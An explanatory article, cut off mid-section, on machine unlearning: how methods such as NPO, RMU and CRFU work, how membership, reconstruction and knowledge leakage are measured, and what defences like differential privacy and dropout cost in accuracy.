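# How well defences against leakage from machine unlearning work, and why they fall short

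## What is machine unlearning, and what can leak after it?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it. The subject grew out of laws that give people a right to have their data erased, including the General Data Protection Regulation in the European Union and California's Consumer Privacy Act. In their survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that deleting a record from a company's database does little if a model trained on it still carries its patterns. Copyright holders have made similar demands about books and news articles. Developers also use unlearning to remove knowledge from a language model that could help someone build a weapon.

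A model can still leak information it was meant to unlearn. An outsider may be able to tell that a certain record was once in the training data, reconstruct the record, or extract a supposedly forgotten fact with the right question. Researchers have proposed several defences, but all of them protect only partly. To judge these defences, readers need to know fairly exactly what unlearning is meant to guarantee, how the common methods work and what counts as a leak.

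### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence the developer must remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The standard for judging unlearning is the retrained model, which the developer would have got by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

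Exact unlearning produces a model from the same distribution as models retrained without the deleted data. It is defined by distribution because training is partly random, so two retraining runs on the same data end with different weights. The obvious way to unlearn exactly is to retrain, but retraining a large language model for every deletion request is far too expensive. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights so that it resembles a retrained one.

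How close is close enough? Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let U be the model after unlearning, R the retrained model, and B any set of possible models. Unlearning meets the (ε, δ) condition if, for every choice of B,

P(U ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ B) + δ

P(R ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ B) + δ

For any property a model might have, such as giving one patient's record an unusually high probability, the chance that the unlearned model has it must be at most e^ε times the chance that a retrained model does, plus a small slack δ. The same bound must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and with ε = 1 it is about 2.7. δ bounds the chance that the guarantee fails. In exact unlearning, both ε and δ are zero. When both are small, someone who inspects the unlearned model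 can hardly tell whether the record was ever in the data. The condition does not cover an attacker who can also compare that model with the original.

Requiring only that the unlearned weights lie close to the retrained ones would not prevent leakage, as Guo and colleagues show with a small example. In their linear model, each training example has its own weight, which is non-zero only if the example was present. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight almost to zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but the tiny remainder still reveals that the example was there. Their own method adds random noise during training to hide such remainders, and they prove a guarantee for linear models such as logistic regression. Algorithms with guarantees of this kind take too much computation to run on modern language models, so the methods that follow come with no value of ε, and researchers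 have to judge them by experiment.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Most unlearning methods for language models minimise a sum of two terms, which Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write in the form

forget loss on the forget set + λ · retain loss on the retain set

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss or a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's. λ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to keep the rest of the model intact. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

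Gradient ascent has the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on the forget set, to try to undo what training did. The forget loss it minimises is the average log-probability of the forget-set text, which has no lower limit. However improbable a text already is, making it ten times less probable reduces the forget loss by as much as the first tenfold drop did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the weights therefore keep moving at a steady pace and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject, which they call catastrophic collapse. A developer can stop early, but the right moment varies from case to case without a clear pattern.

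Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It borrows from a method that trains models on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and it drops the preferred half. For a text in the forget set, let r be the probability that the current model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Unlearning starts at r = 1. With a positive setting b (β in the papers), the NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

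(2/b) · log(1 + r^b)

The derivative of log(1 + r^b) with respect to log r is b · r^b/(1 + r^b), and multiplying by 2/b leaves 2r^b/(1 + r^b). Since the original model stays fixed, log r changes exactly as the log-probability of the text does, and the gradient of that log-probability is the gradient-ascent gradient. So, for each text,

NPO gradient = gradient-ascent gradient × 2r^b/(1 + r^b)

With b = 1, the factor is 1 at the start, about 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely, and about 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore starts as gradient ascent, then pushes less on each text as that text becomes less likely.

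The setting b decides how soon this happens. As b approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) follow earlier practice and use b = 0.1, at which the factor is still 0.89 when r = 0.1. The factor still fades eventually, because r is calculated over a whole text. If each of twenty successive words becomes ten times less likely, r is 10^−20 and the factor is again about 0.02.

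Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, the weights drift logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. They also tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from 200 invented authors. When a model had to forget 10% of them, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came statistically close to the retrained model and kept most of its general ability. Lee and colleagues got worse results on news articles, where NPO without a retain loss cut their model's score on questions about the retain set from 55.2 to zero, and adding the ordinary training loss brought it back only to 40.5. These results suggest that the fading factor slows the damage but a retain loss is needed to limit it.

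Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer and draws a random direction u before it starts. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out the two terms:

- The forget loss is the squared distance between the activations on forget-set text and the fixed vector c · u, where c sets the vector's length.
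- The retain loss is the squared distance between the activations on retain-set text and those of the original model.

After training, the later layers receive something close to noise when the model processes text on the forgotten subject. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next word, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical. They also found that RMU is less effective when applied to middle and later layers, and proposed a variant that adapts c to the size of the original activations.

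Researchers still use NPO and RMU as starting points. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) presents NPO as the output-level approach and RMU as the activation-level approach, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU. NPO makes particular texts improbable and RMU scrambles the activations on a particular kind of text. Neither loss measures whether the knowledge has been removed, so a model can satisfy either one while much of the knowledge is still in its weights.

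### Kinds of leakage

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on unlearned models by what the attacker gets: membership, the data itself, or knowledge.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, or was in it and then removed. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on people with a certain disease, and one patient has her record removed. Anyone who can tell that the record was once there learns that she has the disease, even if they can't recover any of the record's contents.

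Data reconstruction recovers the content of the deleted data. For example, if a man withdraws his portrait from the training data of an image classifier, an attacker could still produce a recognisable picture of his face. Qian and colleagues regard data reconstruction as the most severe form of leakage.

Knowledge leakage occurs when a model outputs information that unlearning should have removed. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe a model trained to forget the writer J.K. Rowling. It fails to name her when asked who wrote Harry Potter, but names her when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley. This leak exposes no private record, and the attacker need not care which training document the fact came from.

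### What an attacker can reach

An attack's success rate means little unless we know what information the attacker had. Some attackers have answers from the model both before and after a removal, because they used the service at both times or saved old outputs. The difference between the two versions is a source of leakage. An attacker may see only labels, the few most likely options with their probabilities, or the full list of probabilities, and Qian and colleagues include membership attacks for each of these cases.

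Other attackers see only the unlearned model's answers. They are in the position of an ordinary chatbot user who arrives after the removal and can only vary a question's wording, language or surrounding text.

An attacker who has the model's weights can also read its activations, compute gradients, store the weights at lower numerical precision, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Relearning attacks use brief fine-tuning to bring back forgotten knowledge. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access, and a company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning as a service gives its customers part of it. Some reconstruction attacks need the weights from both before and after unlearning, which few outsiders would have. Many attacks also assume side information, such as a dataset similar to the training data or knowledge of the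 model's architecture.

### Measures and test sets

Researchers usually measure membership inference by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An AUC far below 0.5 is also a leak, because the attacker can reverse the ranking.

This happens in practice, because unlearning can overshoot. A model usually has a low loss on text from its training data. If unlearning raises the loss too little, the removed text still looks like training data, and if it raises the loss too much, the text stands out from text the model was never trained on. Lee and colleagues call these under-unlearning and over-unlearning. They report the difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained model's, as a percentage of the retrained model's AUC, which was 0.47 on their news articles. Two versions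 of NPO leaked membership almost completely, in opposite directions. The version with the ordinary training loss as its retain loss scored +105.8%, an AUC of about 0.97. The version with a penalty on changed predictions scored −95.8%, hardly better than the −99.8% of the model before any unlearning.

Researchers compare a reconstructed image with the original using the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between their pixel values and is zero for a perfect copy. They often also use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two images, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

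The common measure for text is ROUGE, the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. Zero is not the natural target, because even a model that never trained on the forget set can score well above it. On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 when continuing forget-set passages and 33.1 when answering questions about them. ROUGE can also miss a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

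WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a successfully unlearned model should score about 25%, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues report one minus the accuracy instead, so the best result to expect is about 75%. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers activations from "expert" towards "novice" instead of towards a random vector. It lowered the biology score of a model with seven billion weights from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but they don't conclude that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since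 building a weapon takes more than facts. A low score can also mislead, because a different prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model failed to show on the test. The number of questions varies between papers, with 4,157 in one version of the benchmark and 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduces RMU.

MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests unlearning on either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model still recites the text, answers questions about it or shows signs of having been trained on it. It also measures how unlearning affects the rest of the model, including after large or repeated requests. Because the models learn the material by fine-tuning, the researchers can feasibly retrain a model without it for comparison.

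*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is less tidy but closer to real use. It covers 200 famous people about whom language models already contain a good deal of information, and has 13,131 probes for what remains after unlearning. More than half of the probes, 6,984, are adversarial, such as role-play prompts and reversed questions. The benchmark supplies no forget set, on the grounds that nobody could find every training document that mentions a celebrity. There is therefore no retrained model to compare with, so a lower ROUGE score simply counts as better.

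### Protecting people and withholding dangerous knowledge

Much of the literature uses "machine unlearning" to mean both protecting the people whose data was used to train the model and keeping dangerous knowledge from users. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates WMDP from privacy and copyright datasets for this reason. Li and colleagues note that their task requires a method to generalise from limited samples to an entire field of knowledge, whereas a privacy request concerns particular records.

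The two aims also fail in different ways. For privacy, the model must behave as though it had never seen the record, so an obvious gap in its knowledge is itself a leak. If a model produces nonsense whenever one patient is mentioned, it reveals that she was in the data. An obvious gap does no harm when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because revealing that a model once trained on virology papers exposes nobody. That aim fails if the knowledge can come back, from any source. Exact retraining would meet the privacy standard by definition, but it could still leave a dangerous model if the retain set holds enough related material to work out what is missing.

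Published results often blur the distinction between protecting people's data and suppressing knowledge of a subject. Qian and colleagues count all three kinds of leakage as privacy vulnerabilities, but they measure knowledge leakage partly with WMDP, whose questions aren't about private individuals. Doing well on WMDP shows that a defence keeps a subject suppressed, but the defence may not make the patient in the hospital's data any safer.

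## Would exact retraining stop an unlearned model from leaking?

Exact retraining would not stop an unlearned model from leaking. It removes the deleted record's influence from the new model, but other people may have kept the old model, which still reflects the record, or saved its answers. Comparing the two versions can reveal the record, because its deletion caused the differences between them.

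Suppose a company with four employees publishes its total payroll. The employees earn 30, 42, 55 and 61 thousand euros, so the total is 188 thousand. The employee who earns 55 thousand asks the company to delete her record. The company adds up the other three salaries from scratch and publishes the new total, 133 thousand. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract the second from the first to get her exact salary.

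The second total is what the company would have published if she had never worked there, so it meets the (ε, δ) condition with ε = δ = 0. Someone who saw only the second total would learn nothing about her. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum like this to illustrate a differencing attack.

They also show that a guarantee about each release on its own can't prevent such attacks. For example, a program could ignore its data and publish a random string of bits, say 1011. When someone deletes the record 0110, the program flips the bits wherever the record has a 1, and publishes 1101. Each string alone is random and carries no information about the record, but the two strings differ in the second and third places, which reveals the record 0110.

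Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the first release. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) points out that people may choose later deletions in response to earlier outputs, and those choices can carry information about a deleted record. Suppose someone on a message board has Alice's post deleted, then Bob's if Alice had mentioned Bob, or Charlie's if she hadn't. A newcomer who knows this rule can tell whether Alice mentioned Bob by checking whether Bob's or Charlie's post is missing.

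### Detecting that someone removed a record

A classifier's answers leak information in much the same way as the payroll total, though less precisely. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a membership attack that compares a model's answers before and after a deletion. The attacker already has a particular record and wants to know whether the developer removed it. The attacker never sees the model's weights but can query it before and after the deletion, getting a probability for each class each time.

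The attacker also needs a separate dataset to train stand-ins for the real model, called shadow models. The attacker deletes a record from a shadow model's training data, retrains the model, and checks how the probabilities for that record change. These examples are used to train a second classifier to distinguish deleted records from records that were never in the training data. The attacker then applies this classifier to the real model's two outputs.

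Chen and colleagues trained each target model on 5,000 records and retrained it from scratch after deleting one. On a decision tree that predicted income from census data, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing, while the two-version attack reached 0.882. On a logistic regression trained on Instagram check-ins in New York, the AUC rose from 0.490 to 0.983. For a neural network that classified small photographs, it rose from 0.630 to 0.881. In the first two cases, the original model revealed little about its training data until a record was deleted.

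The attack barely worked on some other models. Its AUC was 0.506 for a simple neural network trained on the census data and 0.511 for a network that classified handwritten digits, probably because one record in 5,000 barely changed their outputs. A typical record should affect a model trained on millions even less. Deleting records in batches also weakened the attack. When the developer removed ten records at once from the check-in model, the AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842, because each record's effect was mixed with those of nine others.

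Language models also leak membership. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, with 1.3 and 1.4 billion weights, to guess the age group or income of a comment's author. GPT-4 agents wrote the comments, so they could not have been in the models' earlier training data. In the most restricted version of the Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack, the attacker sees only one score per text, such as the loss, from the model before and after unlearning, and flags the texts whose score changed most.

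Among 64 texts tested on the larger model, an attacker who used the loss and made only one mistake could identify about 28 removed texts after retraining but only 6 after NPO. With the hinge loss, another common score, the attacker found about 4 after retraining and 22 after NPO. If the attacker picked the best score for each of the five unlearning methods, retraining was the most exposed.

Du and colleagues also tested what an outsider could detect from the unlearned model alone. Retraining gave the best protection in this case, although it gave the worst against someone who had also used the model before the deletion. To make the test demanding, they planted texts with wrong labels, which a model is unlikely to reproduce unless it trained on them. After gradient ascent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand still caught 17.23% of the planted texts in one test. An earlier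 auditing method, which uses randomly chosen texts, gave a figure of 1.63%.

### Reconstructing the removed record

An attacker who doesn't have the deleted record may want to recover its contents, which is harder than detecting the deletion. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that anyone who can reconstruct a deleted record can also use the result to tell that a deletion took place.

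For linear models, exact retraining barely gets in the way. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied ridge regression, which predicts a number y from a record x by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, with a penalty on large weights. Let w be the weights before the deletion and w′ the weights after retraining. Let C be a matrix that describes how the features vary together in the original training data, including the effect of the penalty. Training finds the weights by solving a set of linear equations. Subtracting the equations for w′ from those for w leaves

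C · (w − w′) = (y − x·w′) · x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives a scaled copy of the record. Linear models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for every record, and this fixes the scale. The record stays hidden only if the retrained model predicts it perfectly, because then the weights don't change.

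An attacker who has both sets of weights still lacks C, but can estimate it from similar public data. Bertran and colleagues tried this on income records from the American Community Survey and reconstructed the deleted people's records almost perfectly. A leading membership attack on the same kind of model did hardly better than guessing. Their reconstructions were good but less exact for logistic regression and simple image classifiers, where the equation holds only approximately.

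Deep networks are harder to attack because their training is partly random. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, studied an attack by a company that hosts a model for its developer and so receives the weights before and after an unlearning request. Each training example pushes the weights in a particular direction, its gradient, so the difference between the two sets of weights approximates the gradient of the removed image. The attack, called unlearning inversion, searches for an image that would push the weights in the same direction, and favours smooth images over noisy ones.

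Researchers removed one image at a time from classifiers trained on three sets of photographs, then tried to reconstruct it. The reconstruction usually showed a recognisable object when the image was unlearned with a single approximate update. It did not when the model was retrained, because random variation between training runs masked the effect of one image. Some reconstructions after retraining became recognisable, but only with training sets of 4, 8 or 16 images. With eight images, the average squared error was about the same for retraining (0.233) as for the approximate update (0.246).

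So retraining protects deep networks against this attack, but only because the noise of training happens to hide the image. Nobody has set that noise at a level that guarantees protection. Retraining a ridge regression adds no noise, because it has a single best set of weights for any dataset.

A customer who can only query the model before and after unlearning may still learn what kind of data the developer removed. Hu and colleagues built inputs that the original model assigned to a class with near certainty, then looked for the class whose confidence fell most after unlearning. In a test with ten classes of about 50 images each, the developer removed all the images of one class. The attack named the right class in nine cases out of ten after retraining and in all ten after approximate unlearning. When the developer removed only five images of a class, the attack was right in three cases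 out of ten after retraining and nine after approximate unlearning, compared with one expected from guessing.

Du and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Their attacker has both sets of weights, knows which unlearning method the developer used, and tries to recover one text removed from a training set of 1,000. Words are harder to search for than pixels because they don't vary smoothly, so the attack searches among the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then converts the result back into words. On the larger model it recovered 66% to 82% of the words, depending on the unlearning method and the dataset. On the smaller one it recovered 15% to 47%, often in the wrong order. The paper reports these figures for four approximate methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, but not for retraining. If text behaves like images, retraining would make reconstruction much harder,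 but the membership leak would remain.

### Exposing people who never asked for deletion

Deletions can also expose people who did not ask for them, which weakens the argument that these risks are acceptable because the person who asks can weigh them first. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a website publishes the median, 40. The person who earns 60 withdraws. With an even number of people left, the site publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30, which is another person's previously private salary.

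An exact median is a poor example of privacy, though, because publishing it always reveals somebody's value. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that is safe if the provider performs it only once. By "safe" they mean differentially private, so that any one person's record has a limited effect on what the provider publishes. Differential privacy uses the same (ε, δ) inequality as the unlearning condition, but compares what the provider publishes with and without that record.

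They prove that some tasks meet this standard when the provider publishes its answer once, but leak almost the whole dataset when the provider recomputes the answer after each deletion. The attacker needs to control only a small number of records, which must grow with the size of the dataset but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The construction mixes people's records with the attacker's blank markers. It also divides a fixed list of n questions, each about how many people fall into a certain group, into blocks of t questions. The provider must estimate the number of markers, use that estimate to select a block, and publish approximate answers to its questions. One block of noisy answers reveals little about anyone.

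But when the attacker deletes enough markers, the count corresponds to another block, and a provider that faithfully recomputes its answer has to publish that block too. Eventually the attacker has approximate answers to all n questions. Earlier work had shown that such answers are enough to reconstruct almost every record, unless their errors are at least of order √n. If the provider's count may be off by k, the attack takes 3kn/t markers. Larger blocks reduce that number, and they can be made large enough that the attacker needs only a tiny share of the dataset.

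This task is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary classifier would leak its training set. The proof also allows a larger δ than is customary, and the attacker needs more records if δ is smaller. But the result holds for every algorithm that performs the task, and it applies to every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including the (ε, δ) condition of Guo and colleagues. A developer can therefore fully meet the usual standard and still expose nearly everyone whose data remains in the training set.

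Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement, which they call undeleted-safe. Someone who has only the first release and the values of the deleted records must be able to convincingly imitate everything an attacker sees over a series of deletions. The later releases then reveal nothing new about the people who remain. The payroll total meets this requirement because the new total, 133, is the first total, 188, minus the deleted value, 55. The median fails because the new median, 30, can't be worked out from the first median, 40, and the deleted value, 60.

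The new definition doesn't cover what the first release reveals, or what a deletion reveals about the person who requested it, so it doesn't protect the employee who earned 55. Some older definitions would protect her, but they are so strict that they rule out publishing exact totals, and even running a message board where people can take down their posts.

Protecting only the people who remain also allows more accurate results. A provider can publish a total with added noise, then subtract each deleted value exactly. The remaining people keep their differential privacy, and the error stays the same however many people leave. If the provider also wants to protect those who leave, the error must grow at least logarithmically with the number of deletions.

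Experiments on ordinary classifiers show a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues had already tested the records that remained after a single deletion and found an AUC below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores with a larger deletion. The attacker gets 5% of the training data removed, queries the model before and after, and tries to tell which other images are in the training set. Someone verifying a deletion would have good reason to query both versions anyway.

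The attack uses changes in the model's confidence after retraining. The model stays confident about images it has memorised, while its confidence in images it never saw shifts more. The researchers scored the attack by balanced accuracy, the average of its success on images that were in the training data and on images that were not. Guessing gives 0.5. On photographs of objects, the attack reached 0.91 and 0.94 for two kinds of network, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for an attack that used only the original model. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 0.82 for both networks, compared with 0.69 and 0.70.

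The house-number results are probably the better guide. For one of the networks trained on objects, retraining cut accuracy on unseen images from 81% to 67%, an unusually large change for a 5% deletion, and the attack exploits such changes. On house numbers, accuracy changed by less than a point, yet comparing the models from before and after the deletion still added about 12 points to the attack's score. All these models classified their training images perfectly before the deletion, so they were already easy targets.

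Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, combined the two aims in an attack called TC-UMIA. It uses the probability the model gave each record's correct answer before and after unlearning to sort records into three groups: removed, retained and never seen. With equal groups, guessing would sort 33% of records correctly. After retraining, TC-UMIA sorted 59%, 80% and 93% correctly on three image datasets, while an adapted version of the attack by Chen and colleagues sorted 51%, 62% and 86%. On a small language model that rated the sentiment of sentences, TC-UMIA sorted 74% correctly after retraining and 71% after NPO.

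Fu and colleagues also found that an older attack, which uses one model at a time, recognised more of the retained images after retraining. On one dataset, the share rose from 82% to over 90%. They attribute this to the model fitting the remaining data more closely after the forget set is removed. However, this share counts only correctly recognised images, so part of the rise could come from the attack flagging more images overall, including ones the model wasn't trained on.

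TC-UMIA works best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data. On one dataset, it sorted 53% of records correctly when both versions of the model overfitted heavily, but only 38% when neither did. Chen and colleagues found that overfitting made little difference to their attack. The results may differ because TC-UMIA has the added task of recognising retained records, which are hard to tell apart from new data when a model behaves similarly on both.

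### What the simple countermeasures cost

The easiest defences to apply limit what the model outputs. A developer can publish only the highest probabilities, or only the predicted label. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. Other defences change the training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step so that it memorises less. Training with differential privacy usually limits how far each example can push the weights and then adds random noise.

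The table compares results after exact retraining. The scores use different scales. Guessing would score 0.5 in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, and 33% in those by Fu and colleagues.

| Defence | Test | Attack score without and with the defence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability only | Chen and colleagues, check-ins | 0.97 → 0.95 | None |
| Label only | Chen and colleagues, check-ins | 0.97 → 0.45–0.55 | None |
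| Label only | Fu and colleagues, photographs | 63% → 53% | None |
| Temperature scaling | Chen and colleagues, check-ins | 0.97 → 0.61–0.65 | None |
| Dropout | Fu and colleagues, photographs | 63% → 44% | 68% → 63% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | Fu and colleagues, photographs | 63% → 35% | 68% → 50% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | Fu and colleagues, photographs | 63% → 34% | 68% → 47% |
| Differential privacy | Xue and colleagues, four models | 0.82–0.94 → 0.51–0.53 | Falls by 33–43 points |

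Publishing only the top probability gives almost no protection, because that probability still changes when the record is deleted. Publishing only the predicted label looked much more effective in the older test, since deleting one record rarely changes the label. It protected less well in Fu and colleagues' test because their attacker knows the correct label for each record. Their model correctly labelled every training image but only 68% of new ones, so a wrong label revealed that an image was new. Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities by querying the model with many slight variations of a record, and they expect their attack to work again in that case.

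Temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the probabilities less informative for users. It works only on models that convert raw scores into probabilities in the standard way, which excludes decision trees. Someone who knows the constant can also calculate the original probabilities exactly. None of these limits on the output affects an attacker who has the weights, such as the hosting company in the experiments by Hu and colleagues or anyone who downloaded both versions of an open model.

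Hu and colleagues tried three ways of altering the weights after approximate unlearning. Adding enough noise to blur the reconstructions lowered the model's accuracy by about 7%. Deleting the least important weights lowered it by 17% to 41%. Further training on 100 extra images blurred the reconstructions and, at moderate settings, raised accuracy by 6% to 17%. This gain is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that all three defences sacrifice much of the model's usefulness. It may come from the additional data, which a developer won't always have.

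Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise. It lowered accuracy by five points on the photographs in the table and by four on the language model, where the attack's score fell from 74% to 50%. On another image dataset, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the attack still sorted 58% of records correctly. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. On images of house numbers, Xue and colleagues trained one network for 10 passes through the data instead of 200, which lowered their attack's score from 0.82 to 0.63 and accuracy by about five points. On photographs of objects, the same change lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points, and the attack still scored 0.81.

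Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof, and it reduced every membership attack in the table to roughly the level of guessing. But it also lowered the language model's accuracy from 46% to 31% at ε = 5, on a task with five possible answers. Chen and colleagues report much the same protection for logistic regression but don't say how much accuracy fell. If the guarantee is strong enough, the developer hardly needs to unlearn at all, because no single record has much influence on the model.

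The guarantee also weakens with every new version. If a developer retrains after each request, and each version on its own satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, the simplest bound for someone who has seen the original and ten successors is ε = 11. At that level, one person's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 60,000. The reconstruction that Cohen and colleagues describe combines many releases that are each harmless on their own. To prevent it, a developer must add enough noise to protect the whole series, which for some tasks makes the answers too inaccurate to use. Compression, which limits what a model keeps about each input, is meant to shrink the difference between versions without losing as much accuracy to noise.

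## Can compressed representations hide the erased data?

In small tests, compression made it harder to reconstruct an erased image or to tell that the developer had removed it. The developer trains the model so that its internal summary of each input keeps what the task needs and little else. Someone who compares the model's answers before and after a deletion can then learn less about the erased data. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an unlearning method based on this idea, called compressive representation forgetting unlearning. The method protected simple images better than complex ones, and the theory behind it has gaps. No experiment has combined strong compression with a large deletion.

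### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a folder holds eight numbered photographs, four of cats and four of dogs, and someone picks one at random. Identifying it takes three bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A summary that gives the photograph's number has three bits of mutual information with the choice. A summary that gives only "cat" or "dog" has one bit, because it leaves four photographs possible. A random number unrelated to the choice has zero bits.

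Let X be a model's input, Y the correct label, and Z the representation, the list of numbers that the model computes from the input. Write I(Z; X) for the mutual information between the representation and the input. Training with an information bottleneck minimises

β · I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

Lowering I(Z; X) discards detail about the input, and raising I(Z; Y) keeps what the model needs to predict the label. The setting β controls how strongly training penalises detail. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the ideal summary of the eight photographs is the one-bit version.

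Mutual information is hard to calculate in a deep network because it depends on the representations of all possible inputs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces the objective with a bound that a network can optimise. The encoder turns each input into a probability distribution and samples Z from it. This randomness makes it difficult for Z to preserve small peculiarities of an input.

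CRFU uses a bell curve, or Gaussian, for each dimension of Z. Training penalises the curve for differing from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every input produced the standard curve, Z would carry no information about the input. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. In one dimension, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

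½ · (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

With a mean of 1 and a deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ · (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or about 0.82. With a mean of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.95, it is about 0.008. The second curve is so close to the standard one that a single draw from it gives almost no information about the input. The penalties add up across dimensions, and the average total over all inputs is at least I(Z; X), so a low average guarantees low mutual information.

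### How CRFU forgets

A CRFU model has two parts, an encoder that produces Z and a predictor that turns Z into a label. The developer first trains both on all the data, minimising the ordinary prediction loss plus β times the Gaussian penalty. When a deletion request arrives, the developer freezes a copy of the trained model, then adjusts the original to minimise the sum of four terms:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
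|---|---|---|
| Gaussian penalty on the forget set | β · β_u | Removes information about the inputs from Z |
| KL divergence between the frozen and new representations | β | Keeps the encoder near its old behaviour |
| Log-probability of the forget set's labels | β_u | Makes the predictor less likely to give those labels |
| KL divergence between the frozen and new predictions | 1 | Keeps the predictor near its old behaviour |

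β has the same value as in the original training and sets how much the encoder's terms count. The unlearning rate, β_u, sets how hard the method forgets compared with how firmly it holds on to the old model.

In principle, the two terms that preserve old behaviour should cover all the training data. Wang and colleagues calculate them on the forget set alone, because they consider it impractical to store the original data and retrain on it. The method is therefore fast and needs no retain set, but it also pulls the model back towards its old behaviour on the records it is supposed to forget.

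The one-dimensional example shows how strong that pull is. Suppose the encoder originally gave a removed image a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With β_u = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the sum of the two representation terms alone is lowest at a mean of about 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.52, and the penalty falls only from 0.82 to 0.76. With β_u = 1, the minimum is at a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80, and the penalty falls to 0.23. The value of β does not affect these results because it multiplies both terms.

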